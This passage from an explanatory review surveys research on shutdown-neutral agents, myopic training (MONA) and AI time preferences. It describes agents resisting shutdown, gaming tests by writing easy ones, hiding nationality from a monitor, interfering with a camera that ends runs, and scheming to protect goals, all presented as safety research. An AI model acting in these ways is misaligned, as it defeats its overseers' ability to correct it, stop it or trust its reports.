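This is evidence for Thornley's argument, because the models were trained only to choose at random between certain run lengths but also became less willing to pay for longer ones. More randomness wouldn't explain the change, since Llama already paid less than 50% of the time and moved further from 50%. But Neutrality requires the probability of paying to be zero, and an agent that pays 22.7% of the time has about a 92% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities.

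The models may also have learned something other than neutrality. A neutral agent should delay shutdown when doing so improves the score at every run length. After training, Qwen usually did, but Llama did so less often, as if it had learned not to interfere with shutdown. Llama's behavior might be safer, but it isn't what the theory predicts.

Thornley thinks POST should be easier to instil than good values, because designers can observe the length of a run exactly and so reward the right behaviour accurately, and because a condition as simple as POST is more likely to carry over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues treat this claim as a hypothesis for future work. Their prompts were short multiple-choice questions with nothing at stake, so their results can't show whether a capable agent with bad goals would stay neutral.

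### What it costs to ignore shutdown

Neutral agents can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. People shut it down before the next step with a 1% chance if it works and a 99% chance if it steals. If it isn't shut down, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it isn't ($102 rather than $101).

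Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases not paying leaves you richer. The argument leaves out that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley answers a similar comparison, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car while you are away. You should pay, because you would rather pay and find the windscreen intact than keep the money and find it smashed. A POST agent has no such preference between histories of different lengths. Thornley's reply defends the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the agent would be useful to anyone else.

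Thorstad's main objection is that DReST makes agents less useful. Even if pressing the button in a gridworld gave a DReST agent time to collect a thousand more coins, it would still press it only half the time, so there is no limit to how many coins it could forgo. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss because it compares the agent only with others that chose the same run length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins collected would better match the ordinary meaning of "useful".

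Thornley responds to the stealing example by saying that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike breaking the law. This works for mistakes that people notice in time and can reverse, but an agent can cause some harms in a single step, before anyone can shut it down.

This drawback is smaller for physical dangers, because only a shutdown signal ends a history. Suppose a rubbish-collecting robot expects the shutdown signal at step 5. If it crosses a busy road now, it has an even chance of earning 4 or being hit by a car and earning nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it earns 3. The history is the same length whether or not a car hits the robot, so the robot prefers the higher average and waits.

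### When a neutral agent might still resist

Neutrality prevents resistance only if resisting leaves the agent worse off at some run length and no better off at any other. Thornley thinks this condition almost always holds, since resources used to resist can't go towards the agent's goals. One exception is that an agent might block shutdown by accident, for example by building its paperclip factory on top of the only off switch because that is the most convenient site. Several independent off switches would make this unlikely to matter.

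Another exception is an agent that treats its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose that if the paperclip agent resisted and survived, it would learn that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting is then worth 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one, while allowing shutdown is worth 1 and 3. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, and Neutrality+ with equal weights favours resisting by 10 to 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer feeble attempts. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a second step from 10% to only 10.01%.

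An agent may also want to prepare in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose it has made $2 and is waiting for news. There is a 50% chance that the news is bad, in which case the agent will have a long run and make nothing more. If the news is good, it will make another $3 in a long run, but there is an 80% chance that it will be shut down before then. It can build a robot now that will cut this chance of shutdown to 20%.

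Short runs are worth $2 with or without the robot. The average long run is worth $2.50 without the robot and $3.33 with it, because the robot increases the share of long runs that follow good news. If the agent weights short and long runs equally, it will pay up to about 42 cents for the robot. Once the news has arrived, the robot affects only the chance of each run length, so the agent wouldn't pay to resist and would dismantle the robot if paid a cent. Neutrality+ can therefore make an agent time-inconsistent, and a trader could sell it the robot for 40 cents and then pay it one cent to take the robot apart. Thornley expects such commitments to be too expensive in most cases, and the cheapest ones to be easy for people to spot.

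### Exploiting the gaps

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with something worse than it could have kept. Suppose the coin agent is set to have a long run with 3 coins. A trader offers to swap this for a short run with 1 coin, and then to swap that for a long run with 1 coin. The agent has no preference between the two options in either trade. If it accepts each offer half the time, it has a one-in-four chance of ending up with a long run and 1 coin when it could have kept 3.

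Thornley's answer is "resolute choice", which means making a plan and sticking to it. For example, the agent could refuse any option worse than one it has already given up. Some philosophers call this irrational because it makes present choices depend on the past. Thornley replies that designers need an agent that can do this, whether or not it counts as rational. The agent needs memory to track what it gave up, as did the agents in earlier sections whose preferences depended on more than the current state.

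The pump also works only when run lengths are certain. Neutrality+ gives the agent a complete ranking of lotteries over the same run lengths, and Thornley argues that a competent agent will face only such lotteries in practice. The trader with the robot doesn't rely on a gap in the agent's preferences, so completing those preferences for certain run lengths wouldn't stop that trade.

A related worry is that an agent would notice the danger of money pumps and fill the gaps in its preferences, perhaps by starting to prefer longer runs. If resolute choice protects it from money pumps, it has no reason to do this. But further training could presumably still remove its neutrality, since the ordinary gridworld agents learned to choose long runs just from being rewarded for coins. Designers would then have to keep discouraging repeated run lengths whenever they retrained the agent.

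### New agents that aren't neutral

A neutral agent might also build other agents to help with its work, and these might resist shutdown. In an online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a co-author conceded that POST alone doesn't prevent this. If a new agent would help enough at each possible run length, a POST agent will build it, much as the all-year agent in the factory example would build a second system that nobody could correct.

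Thornley gives two reasons to expect this to be manageable. First, the easiest way for an agent to make a capable new agent is to copy itself, and an exact copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. Making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require training it, and the original agent would then have to get the new one to do what it wants. Second, a neutral agent won't give up anything to hide what it is doing in order to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a good chance of noticing. The argument about copying is weaker if other capable systems already exist, because the agent could hire one of them instead of building its own.

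## What training on short horizons does to an agent's goals

A designer can also try to limit how far ahead an agent plans by changing how it learns. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind method, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", that trains an agent one step at a time and leaves the foresight to an overseer.

At step i, ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected value of

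rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Removing the later rewards is the same as setting γ to 0. The approval then puts back as much concern for the future as the overseer can justify.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want, and it is multi-step if it takes at least two steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might weaken a check on its work and then hand in bad work. Ordinary training reinforces the first step because it leads to a higher reward later. Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count towards the first step, so the agent has no reason to weaken the check unless doing so raises its immediate reward or the overseer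 approves of it. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

In principle, a MONA agent can be as capable as any other. If the approval equals the discounted value of acting optimally afterwards, rᵢ + Aᵢ is the quantity the Bellman equation maximises, so the best single step is also the best long-run choice. If the approval equals the value of letting an expert take over, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But it won't learn strategies whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

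### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The model was rewarded for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model got a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both models began training with instructions to program badly, because Gemini was already too good at these problems for training to improve it.

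In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The data were biased so that nationality predicted the "right" answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about that. The ordinary model scored more, although a monitor that read its summaries found almost no mention of nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, only the ordinary model's score fell sharply, which shows that it was passing on nationality in a hidden form.

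The monitor's contribution is less clear. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and the ordinary model still hid the information. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

The third environment is a small grid in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver one box. An agent that interferes with the camera can deliver two. Agents that planned one step ahead with good approval delivered one box, and agents with longer horizons were more likely to interfere. MONA also corrected an agent that had started out interfering every time, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering how to interfere.

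Approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on the step's outcome. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made the decision, and its score served as the approval for the summary. The hidden use of nationality came back because the summary-writer learned to influence the copy.

### What MONA doesn't prevent

MONA can't stop an agent from doing something bad in a single step, such as flattering a user. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult with a very capable agent.

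MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step reward hacking. It removes one incentive, but an agent may stumble on the first part of a scheme because that part is rewarded immediately, or pursue a scheme because of goals it acquired elsewhere. Shorter horizons can raise or lower performance. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, because the first happens to start down the better path.

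*MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking* doesn't recommend the method for current systems, since it usually reduces performance somewhat and people can still notice and correct most reward hacking. The evidence for MONA is limited to two-step tasks for language models and a small gridworld. In another environment, where agents bid against each other in auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion the researchers were looking for, so they couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, begins to study approval that a model has learned, but describes the results as coming from small pilot runs.

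### Counting the future twice

The overseer's approval works because the agent doesn't also plan ahead. Suppose an agent can finish a job now for a reward of 6, or prepare first and get 4 at the second step. The overseer correctly predicts the later reward and gives preparation an approval of 4.

| | Reward at step 1 | Approval at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | True total | One-step score | Sum of everything |
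|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Prepare first | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A MONA agent compares 6 with 4 and correctly finishes now. An agent that sums rewards and approvals over both steps counts the later 4 twice, so it prepares first.

The error grows with the length of the task. If the overseer predicts every later reward correctly, a reward at step 3 counts once when it arrives and once in each of the two earlier approvals, so a reward at step n counts n times. With discounting, its weight is nγⁿ⁻¹ instead of γⁿ⁻¹. At γ = 0.9, a reward at step 10 has 3.9 times the weight of a reward at step 1, when it should have 0.39 times. For agents that plan several steps ahead, Farquhar and colleagues give a formula that avoids this error by adding approval only once, at the end of the planning window. But in the grid experiment they seem to have added it at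 every step, which may have affected the agents with longer horizons. This probably doesn't explain why those agents interfered with the camera, since a second box nearly doubles the ordinary reward anyway.

The result is worse if the agent can collect approval for getting close to a goal without ever reaching it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this confusion of reward with value, using a world with three states:

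- The common state gives 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The instrumental state gives −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer gives the instrumental state a reward of 5 instead of −1 because it leads to something good. Under these rewards, a full cycle earns 105, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises its average reward will therefore stay there forever, which earns −1 per step by the original rewards, the worst possible result.

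With these numbers, even a signal made up of 97% true reward and 3% long-run value keeps the agent in the instrumental state. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum share of value, however small, this happens if M is large enough and ε small enough. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely revisit the rewarding states but can easily linger in promising ones. In an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. Similarly, an agent rewarded for progress towards shutting down might stay on to keep collecting the reward.

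Learned rewards often contain value because people look ahead when they compare two short clips of behaviour. A standard learning method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with single-step clips and enough data, this method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. A one-step learner could use this signal well, but a far-sighted one would make the mistake above. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a model of people's choices that learns reward and value separately.

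An overseer could also score each action by how much worse it is than the best one available. In the two-step example, finishing now would score 0 and preparing first would score −2. A far-sighted agent can't build up a high total by lingering, because no score is above 0. Marklund and colleagues cite a result by Knox and others that this scoring method preserves the optimal policy, although agents did poorly in experiments where the scores were only approximately right.

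### Myopic training and myopic thinking

MONA controls what training rewards, but it doesn't directly control what the agent wants. *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training, which concerns the rewards, from myopic cognition, which concerns what the agent wants. It says that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but isn't enough to ensure it, and that nobody has yet defined myopic cognition precisely.

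Its main example is a button that gives an agent 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about its reward in this episode should press it. The post treats refusal as a warning sign, because an agent that hid its aims during training in order to pursue them later would also be giving up reward now for more later. It describes four reasons why a myopic agent might refuse:

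- It may reason that its predecessors think as it does. If they all press, each gets 1 − 10 = −9, and if none presses, each gets 0. Refusing is then evidence that the previous agent refused too, which makes this one 9 better off.
- It may not know when it is. If the penalty falls on every episode after the thousandth, an agent that gives more than a 10% chance to being in one of those episodes does better by refusing.
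- It may think its existence depends on its choice. In a variant with two buttons, one gives the agent 1 and ends the run, and the other costs it 1 and gives its predecessor 10. The agent may pay in case its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist.
- It may have a different goal, such as never pressing buttons, and pursue that goal myopically.

The first three depend on how the agent reasons about copies and simulations of itself. The post suggests designing a "dumb decision theory" under which agents never cooperate with their copies, never doubt where they are and never modify themselves into agents that do. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, meets some of these conditions, but an agent using it would have a reason to modify itself. A commenter thinks standard training already discourages cooperation between copies if it includes suitable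 situations, but sees no similar guarantee against self-modification.

The fourth reason, which is harder to remove, is that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, just as the twitching of Shah's robot fits some utility function. Knowing that an agent is myopic is therefore never enough to show that it is safe.

### Six routes to caring about later episodes

An agent may also fail to be myopic at all. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI that gets a reward at the end of each day for the stamps it collected that day, and describes six ways it could come to care about, or act for, later days:

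- It may imitate someone with long-term goals. A language model that plays an ambitious businessperson may take on that character's plans.
- A long-term goal may be simpler to learn. "Collect stamps" doesn't need an end time, but "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight" does.
- A slower process may select for it. Suppose 100 collectors learn from their recent results, but every 50 days the designers replace the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. This favours collectors that sacrifice stamps today for more next week.
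- It may trade. Somebody could offer it stamps today in return for money tomorrow, or it could cooperate with its past and future selves as in the button example.
- Its reward may depend on predicted consequences. If a programmer judges a new feature by how many users it will attract, an AI may learn to predict the number of users and choose features that increase it.
- Caring about the future may raise its reward today. A collector that wants only blue stamps misses many others. If it also cared about later days, it might collect every colour to keep training from changing its goal. It would then get more reward, so training might reinforce its concern for the future.

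One reader of the post ranked simplicity, selection and predicted consequences as the most likely routes and trade as the least likely, and its author found this reasonable. Selection has some experimental support. Krueger and colleagues found that adding an outer loop of selection sometimes made agents act to benefit later episodes. They also found that a Q-learning agent sometimes did so without one.

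The route through predicted consequences matters most for MONA, because the overseer's approval is this kind of prediction. An agent that learned to please the overseer would behave the same as one that learned to want the outcomes the overseer predicts, as long as the predictions were accurate.

### Goals that outlast the episode

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. This behavior, which he calls scheming, requires a goal that extends beyond the episode. Such a goal could arise for reasons unrelated to scheming, or because it motivates the AI to do well in training, as in the blue stamps example.

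The basic argument against expecting goals that extend beyond the training episode is that training puts no direct pressure on an AI to have them. If training depends only on consequences within a month, it can't penalize an AI for ignoring what happens in a trillion years. It will penalize an AI that gives up reward this month for the sake of the distant future, but an AI with long-term goals can avoid that penalty by deliberately performing well to protect them. Carlsmith points out that the argument applies equally to episodes of five minutes and of a year.

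He still suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode more likely. An AI that has learned to plan over a month will have better models of long-term consequences and more practice thinking about them, so less has to change for it to become a schemer. He also has an intuition, which he calls "very hazy", that such an AI might start to care about the indefinite future. Simplicity doesn't clearly support this intuition, because "a month" is no more complicated than "five minutes".

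Short episodes can also produce long-term goals if people judge each episode by its expected long-term results. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't run many year-long episodes, so it may reward actions that look likely to raise that profit. The AI may then learn to care about the profit itself, or only about the company's assessment. In the first case it has a goal beyond the episode, even though no later event affected its training. Carlsmith thinks this method could be riskier than waiting for the results, because an assessor who can't see them may not notice that the AI has learned a slightly different goal. This is a serious concern for MONA, which deliberately avoids using observed outcomes.

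It would help if people could carry out long-term projects using AIs that have only short-term goals. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year but doesn't know how. They could ask an AI for one step at a time and reward each suggestion as soon as they had judged it. If they can recognise good steps that they couldn't think of themselves, an AI that wants only the immediate reward could help them reach their goal. Carlsmith thinks AIs like this could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs and running short experiments.

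He also lists reasons for doubt. Some steps may be too hard for people to judge, designers may be unable to give an AI only short-term goals, and somebody could easily turn a capable short-term planner into a long-term one. Companies may also prefer AIs that pursue long-term goals directly. Even ordinary safety training pushes models toward long-term goals, since a company wants its model to refuse to help with a weapon whether the harm would come tomorrow or in ten years.

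### A discount factor is also an engineering choice

The discount factor γ used in training is similarly weak evidence of what an agent wants, because engineers often choose it to make learning easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that estimates of long-run reward can be extremely noisy early in training, and a lower γ reduces this noise. If each reward includes independent noise with variance 1, the variance of the discounted sum is 1/(1 − γ²), or about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99.

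A shorter horizon can also reduce overfitting, where an agent learns accidental features of its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues cite work by Jiang and others on this. MONA has a different purpose, which is to prevent reward hacking, and that can happen even if everything the agent learned carries over perfectly to new situations.

An engineer who lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 for either reason hasn't decided that the agent should care less about next week. The change may not affect what the agent learns, since a range of discount factors can favour the same behaviour, as in the corridor example. A very low γ is more informative, because it means training never favoured giving up much reward now for a distant gain. But the agent may have learned to care about the future from another source, such as the human writing that a language model learns from before reinforcement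 learning.

### Asking language models to wait for money

Researchers have tried to measure time preference directly by offering language models the choices economists offer people. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, it estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as the $1,000. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o. As models got larger, the hyperbolic curve fitted their answers better and the geometric curve fitted them worse.

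*Utility Engineering* takes this as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But the shape of a discount curve doesn't determine how patient a model is. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 per month values $1,000 in a year the same as $77 now. The shape may not reflect a preference at all, since an agent that doesn't discount can produce the same curve if it forecasts poorly.

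*EconEvals* (2025) asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and another amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. It converted a model's choices into an annual interest rate only if they were consistent enough. It also tested whether the models could apply an interest rate they were given. At 5%, for example, a model should prefer $106 in a year to $100 now, but not $104. This check helps because a model that can't do the calculation may look impatient or erratic without having any such preference.

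Small changes in the question may matter a lot. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller amount in one week. It took the early payment at 17 cents but waited for the 20 cents when the early payment was 16. If it discounted geometrically at this rate, it would value $100 in a year at between $2 and $6 now, which is implausible for any sensible adviser. When the researchers asked for a reason, the model's reply described the choice as reflecting a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. The model may have been repeating descriptions of people in its training data.

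*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models many choices between a smaller amount sooner and a larger one later, with a neutral instruction to weigh the payoff against the wait. A model with ordinary time preferences should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. Most models didn't show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. One well-fitting curve is therefore poor evidence of a stable preference across models and questions, though these results don't contradict the good fit for GPT-4o.

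*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defends forced choices as a way to separate preference from effort, attention and planning. It also recommends testing whether a fitted discount function stays the same across contexts, and notes that AI systems may need different discount functions from people. The separation helps with measurement, but an agent's behaviour also depends on effort and planning, so the answers are harder to apply to it. A model in these tests doesn't wait for the money it chooses or spend it, and its answer may just be the advice it would give a person.

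It is therefore still unknown whether a model's answers about money predict what it will do in a long task. A direct test would give the same model a task in which it could give up points early for more points later, vary the delay, and compare its choices with those answers.

The "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, don't answer this question either. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes and care about nothing beyond the current step. A model that cares about the next century could still fail at a task that takes a person half an hour.
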